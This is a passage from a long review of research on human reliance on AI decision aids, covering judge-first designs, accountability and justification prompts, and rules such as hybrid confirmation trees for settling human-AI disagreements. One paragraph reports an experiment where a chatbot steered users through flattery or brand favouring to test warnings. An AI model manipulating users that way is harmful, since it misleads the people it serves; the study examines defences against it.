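An experiment by Agudo and colleagues compared the two orders more directly. According to the online training module *Judge first, then ask*, 150 participants gave their judgement either before or after seeing a simulated AI's advice. Those who judged first were nearly twice as likely to be right when the AI was wrong but did worse when it was right, the same trade-off as in the meal experiment.

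*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) used a real face-recognition model rather than a simulated AI. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person. The model was right on 92.5% of the pairs, so these experiments are a better guide to accurate modern systems than the meal experiment, where the AI was wrong on one question in four.

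In one experiment, 80 people saw the model's answer immediately on half of the pairs and had to ask for it on the other half, which they did only 26.5% of the time. When they asked, they followed the answer more often than when it appeared automatically, presumably because they asked when they were unsure. When they didn't ask, they avoided the model's mistakes but also missed its help. Overall accuracy was about the same in both conditions.

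In another experiment, 86 people decided first and saw the model's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They rejected the model's right answers less often, but ended up with its wrong answers more often.

| Share of all face pairs | Model's answer shown immediately | Decide first |
|---|---|---|
| Person rejected the model's right answer | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Person gave the same wrong answer as the model | 2.12% | 2.82% |
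| All mistakes | 7.70% | 6.83% |

The difference in total mistakes was not significant. People who decided first were right on 93.2% of the pairs, marginally more often than the model alone and significantly more often than when they had no help.

For the decide-first experiment, the table suggests the opposite of Kokje and colleagues' conclusion that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. Their conclusion drew on how often people agreed with advice they saw. But people who decided first saw advice only when it contradicted their answer, so they were bound to agree with it less. It is fairer to count every pair, including those where no advice appeared because the person and the model agreed. On 1.92% of all pairs, both independently made the same mistake, and nothing prompted the person to look again.

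Each person saw only three of the model's mistakes in each design, so the figures for those cases are not very reliable. They still suggest that judge-first designs do not always make people more sceptical. Someone who gives an answer, learns that a very accurate model disagrees, and looks at the faces again may catch a mistake of her own that she would otherwise have missed.

Forcing functions have also failed. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, recount a study by Vejandla and colleagues in which 373 people used biased AI recommendations to make decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the effect of the bias, particularly among people low in need for cognition. One possible reason is that some people already shared the AI's bias, so thinking longer did not help much because their own reasoning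 led to the same wrong answer.

Evidence from chatbot conversations is no more encouraging. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to steer them, for example through flattery or by favouring a brand. Without any protection, people followed the steered recommendations 71.7% of the time. A warning at the moment of steering cut this to 53.7%. When the warning also required a written reply, the figure was 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the others. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment cannot show that requiring a reply made the warning less effective, but it gives designers no reason to expect that demanding more effort from users always protects them better.

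### Attachment to the first answer

A judge-first design can improve on the user's own answer only if she is willing to change it. *Beyond AI advice*, a reanalysis of ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, suggests that people usually are not. People disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. In those cases, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent.

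Kokje and colleagues found a hint of the same reluctance in how confident people felt. After the model contradicted them, people who correctly kept their answer were more confident than people who ended up wrong. People who correctly switched to the model's answer were not, so being persuaded seems to feel much like making a mistake.

The reanalysis compares ordinary AI advice with a different arrangement, in which a person and the AI answer separately and a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, decides whenever they disagree. This arrangement was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points when pooled. It made better use of right advice but filtered out less wrong advice:

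| When the AI contradicted the person | Person with AI advice | Second person decides |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (21% of all cases): ended with the right answer | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong (13% of all cases): ended with the right answer | 80% | 47% |

In every 100 cases, the person with AI advice would resolve about 17 or 18 of the 34 disagreements correctly, and the second person about 21. The second person does better because the AI is right in most of the disagreements. If the AI were wrong in most of them, the person who kept her first answer would do better.

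*Judge first, then ask* presents these results as a reason to write down your own answer before you open the AI's, but they support a narrower claim. The benefit came from a second person with a fresh view, and the first person never had to change her mind. The reanalysis does not compare judging first with seeing the advice first, because in at least two of the ten datasets the people who received AI advice had already recorded their own answers. Someone who writes down an answer and then weighs the AI's objection alone is in much the same position as the people who adopted correct advice 34% of the time.

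### The same idea in forensic science

Forensic examiners face a similar problem, and Itiel Dror and colleagues have proposed a rule for it called linear sequential unmasking. Under this rule, an examiner comparing a smudged fingerprint from a crime scene with a clear one from a suspect first studies the smudged print and writes down its features, and only then sees the suspect's. If she saw the clear print first, she might look for its details in the smudged one. She can revise her notes after the comparison, but the originals stay on record so a reviewer can see what she changed and when.

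A fingerprint examiner can't reach a verdict before she sees a comparison print, so she records her observations of the smudge first. Users of a decision aid could do the same when a full answer would take too long. For example, a radiologist could mark each area that looks abnormal, without categorizing it, before seeing the AI's marks. This would take less time than a complete reading and still show what she noticed on her own.

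Professionals may resist such rules because they seem to imply that someone is careless or dishonest. *A Forensic Science-Based Model* (2025), an article about mental health experts who work for the courts, describes two common fallacies: that ethical practitioners are not biased, and that only incompetent ones are. A rule that everyone must decide before seeing the AI's answer may be easier to accept than a warning about bias because it doesn't single anyone out.

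Withholding information can remove only some sources of bias, however. According to *Clinical Reasoning in Forensic Psychiatry*, Dror distinguishes eight sources, ranging from limits that all human minds share, through a person's training and workplace, to influences specific to one case. A laboratory can withhold case-specific information, such as a suspect's fingerprint, until the examiner has finished her notes, but it can't withhold an assumption she learned as a student. Judge-first design has the same limit, which may partly explain why forcing did not help with the biased violence-risk recommendations.

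### What decides the result

The effect of a judge-first design on accuracy depends on how often the user and the AI are right and on how often she switches. *Beyond AI advice* gives a formula that applies to yes-or-no decisions, on the assumption that the user never changes an answer that the AI agrees with and that the two make their mistakes independently:

accuracy = h × p + h × (1 − p) × (1 − t) + (1 − h) × p × s

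The user's accuracy without the AI is h, and the AI's accuracy is p. When the AI contradicts her, she adopts a share s of its right advice and a share t of its wrong advice. The three terms cover the cases where both are right, where she is right and keeps her answer, and where she is wrong and adopts the AI's right answer.

The table uses the switching rates from the ten datasets (34% and 20%) and then doubles both of them.

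| User alone | AI alone | Final accuracy, usual switching | Final accuracy, twice as much switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 68.5% | 77.0% |
| 75% | 80% | 78.8% | 82.6% |
| 90% | 80% | 89.1% | 88.2% |
| 75% | 95% | 82.3% | 89.7% |

Sticking with the first answer helps a user who is more accurate than the AI but hurts one who is much less accurate. In the bottom row, a user who is right 75% of the time reaches only 82.3% with help from an AI that is right 95% of the time. If people remain reluctant to switch, a judge-first design loses more accuracy as the AI improves. The real figures would differ, because people and AI systems tend to find some of the same cases hard and because switching rates vary with the task.

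A user's skill also matters because, if she is guessing, her first answer contains no information and only gives her something to defend. In one of the ten datasets, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine and were right 51% of the time, barely better than chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time. They would have done better by accepting more of its advice. People do not seem to make this adjustment by themselves. In the reanalysis, the least accurate people were not systematically more willing to take advice than the most accurate, although they had more to gain from it.

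Judge-first design therefore looks most promising for skilled people who are about as accurate as the AI, especially if accepting wrong advice is much worse than rejecting right advice. Kokje and colleagues suggest delaying advice in high-risk work such as passport control or healthcare, and showing it immediately in low-risk work where time matters more. They also point out that under-reliance becomes the bigger worry when the AI is far more accurate than people, as it often is in face matching. Passport control is high-risk and uses very accurate software, so an airport would have to weigh the risk of over-reliance against the risk of under-reliance.

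Time pressure probably weakens the design, though neither Buçinca and colleagues nor Kokje and colleagues varied it. A radiologist with 40 scans left at the end of a shift can meet the requirement by glancing at each scan and clicking a category. Her first answer would be little better than a guess, so she would have good reason to defer to the AI. The software would still record two answers for each scan, which might mislead the hospital into thinking she had read the scans independently.

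### The cost in time

Having users decide first eliminates most of the time savings a decision aid could offer. The law students who reviewed default judgments worked faster with an AI assistant, but they would probably have lost that advantage if they had needed to check every requirement themselves before seeing its answer. Even a 30-second wait per case adds 50 minutes a day for someone who handles 100 cases daily.

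Organisations can limit the drawbacks by asking users to decide first in only some cases. Buçinca and colleagues suggest reserving forcing functions for the few decisions where a model predicts that they will help, based on how uncertain the AI is and how much the user enjoys thinking (their "need for cognition"). *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* also treats need for cognition as a user difference that matters for such a system. According to *Judge first, then ask*, Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2026 that systems that learned when to show a full recommendation, part of one or none did better than systems that always gave the same support.

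A simpler rule, which needs no model of the user, is to have users decide first only on cases where a mistake would be especially harmful and on a few chosen at random. The random cases would give the organisation a fair sample of how well users do alone and keep users in practice on ordinary work. If deciding first adds two minutes to a case, requiring it for ten high-stakes cases and five random ones out of 100 a day would add 30 minutes, compared with 200 for all 100.

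The random cases also keep users from taking a request for a first answer as a sign that the AI is uncertain. If the software asked only when the AI was uncertain, users would soon learn the pattern and might check the advice less carefully in all other cases, where the AI can still be wrong despite high confidence.

An organisation with enough users can test this design on its own cases by randomly assigning people to decide before or after they see the AI's answer. Such a trial is feasible even with busy professionals. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) used random assignment to compare ways for clinicians to work with an AI on diagnoses. The comparison should include how long each decision took and the results on cases where the AI was right, since losses from deciding first are most likely on those cases and could offset its gains on others.

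## Asking users to justify their judgement

When a user records her answer before seeing the AI's, the record shows what she decided, but not whether she thought about it. With a justification prompt, she also gives her reasons. For example, a radiologist who has chosen a BI-RADS category might add that the mass has an irregular edge and was absent two years ago. A colleague can check both reasons against the images.

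If a user has to justify her judgement before the AI's answer appears, she has to find her reasons in the case and in her own knowledge. If she explains afterwards why she accepted or overrode the advice, she can borrow her reasons from the AI. Ferreira and Monteiro (2021), in *The human-AI relationship in decision-making*, want AI explanations to provide such reasons, because doctors and investigators have to justify their decisions to others. Their example is CheXplain, a prototype that marks areas of a chest X-ray and shows contrasting images. It may well help a physician explain a treatment, but her explanation would not show whether she could have reached the same conclusion without the AI.

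### Why expecting to explain might help

On the cost-benefit account of over-reliance, people skip checks when the effort seems greater than the benefit. Someone who may have to explain her decision has more to lose from a careless one. Psychologists call this expectation accountability, and its effects are less dependable than they sound. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the experiments and asked when accountability reduces biases, when it does nothing and when it makes them worse. They concluded that it encourages careful, self-critical thinking mainly when people learn about it before they form an opinion, and when the audience

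- has views they do not know,
- cares about accuracy,
- judges how they reached the decision rather than how it turned out,
- is reasonably well informed, and
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

An experiment in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) shows why the timing and the audience's views matter. The 325 participants gave their opinions on four political issues, including capital punishment. Some believed their answers were anonymous, while others expected to defend them to another participant, who was liberal, conservative or of unknown views. Some people wrote down their thoughts before marking their position on a scale, and others wrote them down afterwards.

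People who knew the audience's views tended to move towards them. People who did not know, and had not yet taken a position, thought more flexibly and self-critically. Those who had already taken a position spent most of their effort defending it. The researchers measured flexibility by scoring the complexity of people's written thoughts. Someone who only called execution barbaric got a 1, the lowest score. Someone who weighed the worst crimes against the risk of executing an innocent person got a 3, and a 5 required explaining how such considerations fit together.

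Complex thinking is not necessarily correct, and opinions about capital punishment can't be marked right or wrong. The evidence on whether accountability improves accuracy is mixed. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) lists studies in which accountable people estimated probabilities better and took contrary evidence more seriously, and others in which accountability made people more defensive or more easily distracted by details that had little bearing on the answer. A user who feels obliged to give several reasons may start to believe the weak ones.

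Tetlock and Mellers also warn that unless accountability improves people's analysis, it can only change the mix of errors they make. If a hospital asks radiologists to justify every missed tumour, they may call more scans suspicious. A trial of a justification prompt therefore needs to measure how well users tell wrong advice from right advice (sensitivity), as well as the catch rate.

In a 2017 interview with Government Executive, Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. The form that helps requires an audience that people respect but whose views they don't know, and no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. This is hard to arrange at work. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) points out that people usually know who will judge them, such as a manager. Staff may also guess what that manager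 wants to hear. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising professionals in a simulated meeting, found that accountability could lead them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to instead of the most accurate information.

If a company has just spent millions on an AI system, its staff may assume that agreeing with the AI is the acceptable choice. One argument for asking staff for their reasons before showing them the AI's advice is that they can't conform to an answer they have not seen. The company could also have a randomly chosen colleague read the reasons without seeing the AI's answer. Both suggestions are inferences from research on accountability between people, not results from tests with decision aids.

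### Accountability for following a machine

The most relevant experiments used simulated cockpits. *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes a study by Skitka in which 80 students kept a symbol aligned with a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they knew that the gauges and map were always accurate and the aid was not. The aid still helped overall, as students with it responded correctly to about 89 events and the others to about 84.

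Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether accountability would reduce these two kinds of error. They held some people accountable for their overall performance, others for only one of accuracy, speed or target tracking, and a comparison group for nothing. People accountable for overall performance or accuracy missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. Accountability for speed or tracking did not have the same benefit. Organisations that monitor only speed, such as a hospital that reviews only how many scans a radiologist reads per hour, may therefore miss this benefit.

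The result was less clear with professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they were accountable had no significant effect. The researchers then found that pilots who felt strongly accountable were more likely to check the automation and made fewer errors. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) likewise report less automation bias among people who considered themselves accountable for their performance or accuracy.

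Careful pilots may simply feel more accountable, so this correlation does not show that making pilots feel accountable would make them more careful. Professional pilots also answer for their decisions every day, so a researcher's instruction probably added little to their sense of accountability. The same could be true of doctors and judges.

When Wilkins reviewed the field in 2019, he found only two published studies of accountability in people who work with automation. One was the 2000 experiment. The other, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students do a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. According to Wilkins, accountable people made fewer errors in both studies.

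Wilkins then ran his own experiment with 40 people, who played a computer game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Half expected to be interviewed about their decisions afterwards. Expecting an interview significantly changed how many resources they shared and both players' individual scores, but not the combined score, how much work the game seemed to involve, or how prepared people felt to justify their play. Only three of the eleven measures changed significantly, so the experiment is weak evidence that the prospect of an interview affects how people use automation. Wilkins also points out that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last, which is a serious gap for software that people use for years.

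### Judging the reasoning or the result

Lerner and Tetlock prefer to judge a person's decision process rather than the result, which is appealing for AI decision aids. A user who sensibly follows an AI that is right 95% of the time will still sometimes be wrong. Punishing her for those errors would teach her to avoid blame, perhaps by rejecting good advice. A reviewer can instead check whether she examined the relevant evidence.

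However, a later experiment found that judging people on their results can work better over time. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be accountable for following guidelines on good forecasting, for their accuracy, for both or for neither. Participants could predict up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date, and update their forecasts as the news changed.

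Accountable forecasters did better than the others, and those accountable for accuracy did better than those accountable for following the guidelines, by a margin that grew over time. Chang and colleagues suggest that people who answer for results are freer to experiment and learn what works. But forecasters accountable for their reasoning shared knowledge more effectively, which improved the accuracy of people who read it. Accountability for both gave better forecasts than accountability for reasoning alone, and better knowledge sharing than accountability for results alone.

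Most users of decision aids have less chance to learn from results, but planted errors could supply some of the missing feedback. An organisation might therefore have colleagues review users' reasons for individual decisions, and use the share of planted errors that users catch to judge results over many cases.

The benefit of asking for justification also depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three studies in which people made judgements from several clues. People held accountable for their process judged better than those held accountable for the outcome when each clue counted separately, but not when the meaning of one clue depended on the others. A justification prompt may therefore help less with a diagnosis, where the same symptom can mean different things in different patients, than with a checklist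 of legal requirements, which is more like the simpler task.

### AI that asks questions

An AI system can also encourage people to reason by asking questions instead of giving an answer. In *A Beautiful Mind*, Koon (2025) criticises systems that "recommend and defend". He argues that AI should support people's reasoning before anyone reaches a conclusion, for example by finding evidence for and against the options they are considering. Koon proposes principles and designs but does not test them.

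Danry and colleagues tested AI feedback phrased as questions in a 2023 experiment in which 204 people judged whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. For example, a statement might be that a vaccine is dangerous because one child fell ill after receiving it. In the explanation condition, the AI would tell people that the conclusion does not follow from a single case. In the question condition, it would ask them whether one child's illness shows that the vaccine caused it. People who saw questions were better at recognising flawed statements than people who saw explanations or had no AI feedback.

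The AI in this experiment was always correct, so the results do not show whether questions protect people from wrong advice. Questions might not, because they can also mislead. For example, an AI that asks a radiologist whether a harmless shadow could be a tumour is suggesting a wrong diagnosis.

Haselager and colleagues propose a stricter version for medicine, which they call a reflection machine. It questions a clinician about her planned decision, citing data or arguments that fit it poorly. If she plans surgery for chronic low back pain, for example, it might point to something in the patient's record that makes surgery less likely to help and ask why she still prefers it. They argue for the idea and describe how a prototype for back pain could work, but they do not show that it improves decisions.

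A clinician receives a reflection machine's questions after she has formed a plan. The opinion experiment suggests that she may then put her effort into defending the plan, especially if other people already know about it. But a question about specific contrary evidence is harder to dismiss than a general request for reasons. A trial could compare the two by giving half of the clinicians a general question and the other half one that refers to the patient's record.

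### Paying people to be right

People might also think harder if their mistakes had consequences for them, even if they never had to explain themselves. *Raising the Stakes* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) tested this with online workers who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, answering before and after seeing the AI's answer, which was wrong about half the time. The analysis covered 85 people.

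Some workers expected a fixed payment, while the others could lose part of a bonus for each wrong answer. A mistake cost $0.80 of a possible $2 on high-stakes reviews and $0.10 of a possible $1 on low-stakes reviews. Workers spent longer considering the advice when the stakes were high.

Haduong and Smith conclude that pressure led people to rely on the AI more appropriately, but the benefit was tiny. On high-stakes reviews, people corrected their own mistakes after correct advice significantly more often than people with fixed pay. The effect size was 0.023, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means everyone in one group scored higher than everyone in the other. High stakes did not make people significantly better than those with fixed pay at keeping a correct answer against wrong advice. Low stakes made them slightly worse at it, which explains most of the apparent benefit of high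 stakes there.

Overall accuracy was 48% with fixed pay and 49% with the bonus, neither better than chance. The bonus group, who could lose money, changed 16.3% of their answers after seeing the advice, compared with 11.6% in the fixed-pay group. But changing more answers is unlikely to help much when the AI is wrong half the time. Pressure may also do harm outside the laboratory. Haduong and Smith cite a survey of business managers by Gazit and colleagues, in which the pressure of responsibility overrode logical reasoning and led to less appropriate reliance on AI.

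### The missing experiment

None of these experiments isolates the effect of writing reasons before seeing AI advice, and there seems to be no direct evidence on it. The cockpit studies changed what people expected to be held accountable for. Danry and colleagues changed how the AI presented its feedback, and Haduong and Smith changed participants' pay. The judge-first experiments asked people to record an answer, but not their reasons for it.

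A trial could test whether writing reasons reduces over-reliance by randomly assigning people to three groups, all of whom answer before they see the AI's advice. One group would only answer, one would also write reasons, and one would spend the same extra time looking at the case without writing, because any benefit might come from the extra time. The researchers would then compare how accurate the first answers were and how often people switched after right and wrong advice. Until someone runs such a trial, the claim is a plausible guess based on related research.

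### How writing reasons could backfire

Putting a visual impression into words can make people worse at using it, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing. In a 1990 experiment, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some participants later spent five minutes describing the robber's face, while others did an unrelated task. Of those who had described the face, 38% picked the robber out of a line-up, compared with 64% of the others.

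Dozens of laboratories repeated the experiment for a joint report by Alogna and colleagues (2014). When people described the face 20 minutes after the video and saw the line-up soon afterwards, the description reduced correct identifications by 16 percentage points. When they described it straight after the video and saw the line-up later, the reduction was only 4 points. The effect is real, but smaller than in the original experiment and dependent on timing. The robber was always in the line-up, which makes it hard to tell whether describing him damaged people's memory or only made them more reluctant to choose anyone.

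A radiologist can look at the scan instead of remembering it, so these results may not apply to her. But she may recognise a tumour from an overall impression that is hard to describe, and asking her to justify her judgement could push her towards features that are easy to put into words. For visual work, it seems safer to have users mark the area that concerns them and to ask for a written explanation only when the case also depends on facts such as the patient's history.

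Writing reasons could also make users stick to a wrong answer. A user who has explained in writing why a claim is fraudulent may find it embarrassing to accept the AI's advice that it is genuine. At the switching rates in *Beyond AI advice*, a user who is right 75% of the time alone reaches 78.8% with an AI that is right 80% of the time. If writing reasons halved how often she adopts the AI's advice, right or wrong, she would reach only 76.9%. To make up for this, writing reasons would have to raise the accuracy of her first answers to about 77.3%.

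Designers can reduce this risk by asking users for evidence before asking for an answer. In the opinion experiment, people thought more flexibly when they wrote before taking a position. The software could have the user note the main evidence on each side before letting her choose, and clearly label her first answer as provisional. Reviewers should also treat a change of mind as normal. Many staff will keep their first answer if they have to write a long explanation whenever they change it but nothing when they keep it.

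In daily work, the most likely problem is that people will stop writing real reasons. After two hundred cases, a user may paste "reviewed file, consistent with guidelines" into every box. Tetlock and Mellers describe how accountability for process can turn into a bureaucratic ritual, in which people work at looking rigorous to their superiors. The organisation would then pay for the extra time and get a record that falsely suggests careful review.

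An organisation can test whether users' reasons are boilerplate by showing a colleague one written reason and five similar cases, and asking which case the reason was written for. A random guess would be right 20% of the time, so if colleagues do little better, the reasons contain almost no information about the cases. Reviewers could also check whether a user's reasons have become shorter or more alike over time, although reasons may be alike because the cases are.

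Users may also have a chatbot write their reasons. This is worse than boilerplate, because the text can refer to details of the case that the user never read. It also gives the user AI advice before she records her first answer, so that answer is no longer an unaided baseline. Software meant to detect AI-written text would probably flag some reasons that users wrote themselves, so it is better to give users less reason to turn to a chatbot. They could justify an answer by clicking on a passage in the file, which takes less time than asking a chatbot for a paragraph. A colleague could also ask users in person about a few randomly chosen decisions, soon after each one.

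Asking for reasons on only a few randomly chosen cases would help with both problems. If the software asked only after the user had examined the file, but before she saw the AI's answer, she could still expect that she might have to explain any case.

### Wording the prompt

The best wording depends on what the organisation later needs to find out. Suppose an assessor is deciding whether to pay for a damaged kitchen floor. The policy covers sudden leaks but not slow ones. A plumber's report describes a split pipe, but one photograph shows mould along the wall, which suggests water had been leaking for some time. The assessor leans towards paying and has not yet seen the AI's recommendation.

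| Prompt | A possible answer | What an auditor can check later |
|---|---|---|
| "Why would you pay or refuse this claim?" | "The damage is consistent with a burst pipe." | Her general line of thought |
| "Which passage or image best supports your decision?" | "Plumber's report, page 2: the pipe had split." | Whether the evidence exists and supports her decision |
| "What is the strongest evidence against your decision?" | "Photograph 4 shows mould along the wall." | Whether she noticed the main problem with the claim |
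| "What would change your mind?" | "A plumber's opinion that the pipe had leaked for weeks." | Whether she changed her decision when such evidence appeared |

Free text lets the assessor mention something the designers did not anticipate, such as a customer who gave two different dates for the leak. It is also the easiest format to answer with a stock phrase. If the company later discovers that the pipe had leaked for months, her sentence about a burst pipe will not show whether she overlooked the mould or saw it and thought it unimportant.

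Asking the user to name her evidence produces a record that is much easier to check. The software can save the passage she selects and show it to the auditor next to her decision. But she may look only for a passage that supports what she already believes, so this prompt could make her more confident without making her more careful.

The question about contrary evidence addresses that problem. If she mentions the mould and still decides to pay, the auditor knows she misjudged its importance and may need training on leaks. If she writes that nothing in the file counts against the claim, she probably missed the photograph and may need more time or a clearer display. In straightforward cases, the prompt may lead people to invent objections and then take them seriously. Users should therefore be able to answer "none found", and auditors should check a sample of those answers.

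*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes asking "what evidence would change your mind?" at high-stakes moments, but does not test this. An assessor who answers the question before seeing the AI's advice has a standard for judging it. If she says that a second plumber's finding of long-term corrosion would persuade her, and the AI then recommends refusal and cites such a finding, she could find it easier to give up her first answer. If the AI cites only the size of the claim, she has a reason to keep her answer. However, she may name evidence that nobody could obtain, or fail to foresee the AI's argument.

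Mitchell and colleagues also suggest asking reviewers what assumption their approval depends on, and tracking whether they look for more information when the stakes are higher. An auditor could compare an assessor's stated reasons with the documents she opened, since someone who cites a report without opening it has probably copied the reason from somewhere else. This monitoring, like planting errors, can turn into surveillance of individual staff, so an organisation could check a random sample of decisions and delete the rest of the activity log.

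No experiment described here compares these four wordings, so the choice must depend on what each would reveal. For the kitchen floor, a reasonable prompt would ask the assessor to click on the strongest evidence for and against paying before she decides. That should take less than a minute and leave little room for stock phrases. Free text could remain optional, and the software could ask the question about changing her mind only for large or unusual claims. It should keep her original entries alongside any later edits, as with a forensic examiner's notes.

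## What to do when the user and the AI disagree

A judge-first design produces two answers to every case, so the organisation needs a rule for turning them into one decision. The choice of rule can change accuracy by several points, even if neither the person nor the AI gets better at the task.

Suppose an insurance assessor makes the right decision on 80% of claims and the AI on 85%, and their mistakes are independent, meaning that a claim that fools one is no more likely than any other to fool the other. On average, 100 claims divide like this:

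| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor right | 68 | 12 |
| Assessor wrong | 17 | 3 |

The assessor and the AI agree on 71 claims and are right on 68 of them, or 96%. On the other 29, the AI is right 17 times and the assessor 12 times, so neither answer deserves much confidence. The next table compares ways of settling those 29 claims.

| Rule for disagreements | Right decisions per 100 claims | Human judgements per 100 claims |
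|---|---|---|
| The assessor's first answer stands | 80 | 100 |
| The AI's answer stands | 85 | 100 |
| The assessor decides again | 83 | 129 |
| A second person decides | 91 | 129 |
| No AI: two people answer, and a third breaks ties | 90 | 232 |

The figure for deciding again uses the average switching rates in *Beyond AI advice*.

If the AI's answer always stands, the assessor's answer never changes a decision, so the AI is in effect deciding alone.

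The rule that brings in a second person is called a hybrid confirmation tree. The second person sees neither earlier answer, and the new answer is final. With h for the first person's accuracy, p for the AI's and h₂ for the second person's,

share of disagreements: d = h × (1 − p) + (1 − h) × p

accuracy = h × p + d × h₂

In the example, d is 29%. A second person who is right 80% of the time brings the total to 91.2%, and one who is right 90% of the time would bring it to 94.1%.

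### When people and AI make the same mistakes

Real mistakes are rarely independent, because some cases are hard for everyone. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, model this with Cohen's kappa, which measures how much more often two deciders agree than their accuracy alone would produce. It is 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree. Applying their formulas to the insurance example gives these results:

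| Kappa, assessor and AI | Kappa, assessor and second person | Claims on which assessor and AI agree | Right when they agree | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 71% | 96% | 91.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 77% | 92% | 87.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 77% | 92% | 85.7% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 83% | 89% | 84.6% |

If the assessor and the AI make the same mistake, they agree and nobody checks the case again. If the assessor and the second person make the same mistake, they outvote the AI even though it was right. In the bottom row, the company pays for extra human judgements and ends up slightly less accurate than the AI alone.

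People seem to share more mistakes with each other than with AI. Berger and colleagues found higher agreement between people than between people and AI in five of six datasets. A second person with different training or experience might therefore be more useful than a close colleague of the first person.

### How the rules perform on real decisions

The six datasets covered skin cancer diagnosis (two sets of images), deepfake videos, criminal rearrest and geopolitical forecasts (two sets of questions). Berger and colleagues compared the confirmation tree with a majority vote in which a third person answered only if the first two disagreed. The tree was more accurate on every dataset, by 2.3 percentage points for rearrest and 10.4 for one set of skin images, and it needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements.

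However, the AI alone was more accurate than the tree on all six. In the ten datasets of *Beyond AI advice*, the two rules are about equally accurate, because the AI and the second person were each right in about 21 of every 34 disagreements. So the organisation could have gained most of the tree's advantage over a person with AI advice by letting the AI's answer stand.

The better reason to involve a second person is to protect against the AI getting worse. Suppose a faulty update cuts the insurance AI's accuracy from 85% to 50%. If the AI's answer stands when it disagrees with the user, the company's accuracy also falls to 50%. If a second person decides instead, and everyone's mistakes are independent, it falls only to 80%. Disagreements would also rise from 29 to 50 in every 100 claims, which should alert the company that something has changed. The law may also require a human decision,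 and with the tree, at least one person has reached every final answer without seeing the AI's.

This protection takes extra work. In *Beyond AI advice*, the share of cases the second person had to decide ranged from 22% (book reviews) to 49% (hotel reviews). Compared with giving one person AI advice, this took an average of about seven extra judgements for each additional correct decision. That could be well worth doing for cancer diagnoses but probably isn't for sorting customer complaints.

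The result depends heavily on who the second person is. In five of the datasets, the researchers divided people into thirds by their accuracy without AI. When someone from the top third broke the ties, the tree beat AI advice by 17 points for the weakest first deciders and by 5.6 points for the strongest. When someone from the bottom third did, the tree was 1 to 3.3 points worse than AI advice. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors read every scan and senior doctors read only the disputed ones.

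Both analyses simulated the tree by recombining answers that people had already given separately. In a real workplace, the second person would know that every case she received was disputed. She might take more care, or she might guess what the others had answered. Mixing in some undisputed cases would make guessing harder and also catch a few shared mistakes.

### Double reading in breast screening

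European Union guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram independently, a practice called double reading. If they disagree about whether to recall the woman for further tests, a third radiologist or a panel can arbitrate. Berger and colleagues suggest using a confirmation tree here, with an AI replacing one of the first two readers, but they did not test it on mammograms.

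Cancer is too rare in screening for overall accuracy to be a useful measure. Suppose 30 of 10,000 women have cancer, and every reader, human or AI, finds 80% of the cancers and recalls 5% of the healthy women. If their mistakes are independent, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Cancers found (of 30) | Healthy women recalled (of 9,970) |
|---|---|---|
| One reader decides | 24 | 499 |
| Recall if either of two readers says so | 29 | 972 |
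| Recall only if both say so | 19 | 25 |
| A third reader settles disagreements | 27 | 72 |

Arbitration finds nearly as many cancers as recalling every patient whom either reader flags, with far fewer false alarms. Real readers tend to make the same mistakes, so the benefit would be smaller in practice. If an AI were one of the first two readers, the radiologists would do about 10,960 readings, including arbitration, instead of 20,960.

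The third reader would receive about 957 disputed scans, of which only about 10 would show cancer. She would therefore face the low-prevalence effect and might dismiss cancers that one of the other readers had found. A hospital that trials this arrangement should count the cancers that each of the other two readers flagged and the third reader then rejected.

A hospital can also adjust the balance between missed cancers and false alarms by changing how suspicious a scan must look before the AI flags it. If the AI flags every scan, a woman is recalled when either radiologist wants it. If it flags none, she is recalled only when both do. Settings in between give different trade-offs, whereas a majority vote among people gives only one.

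### Why people keep their first answer

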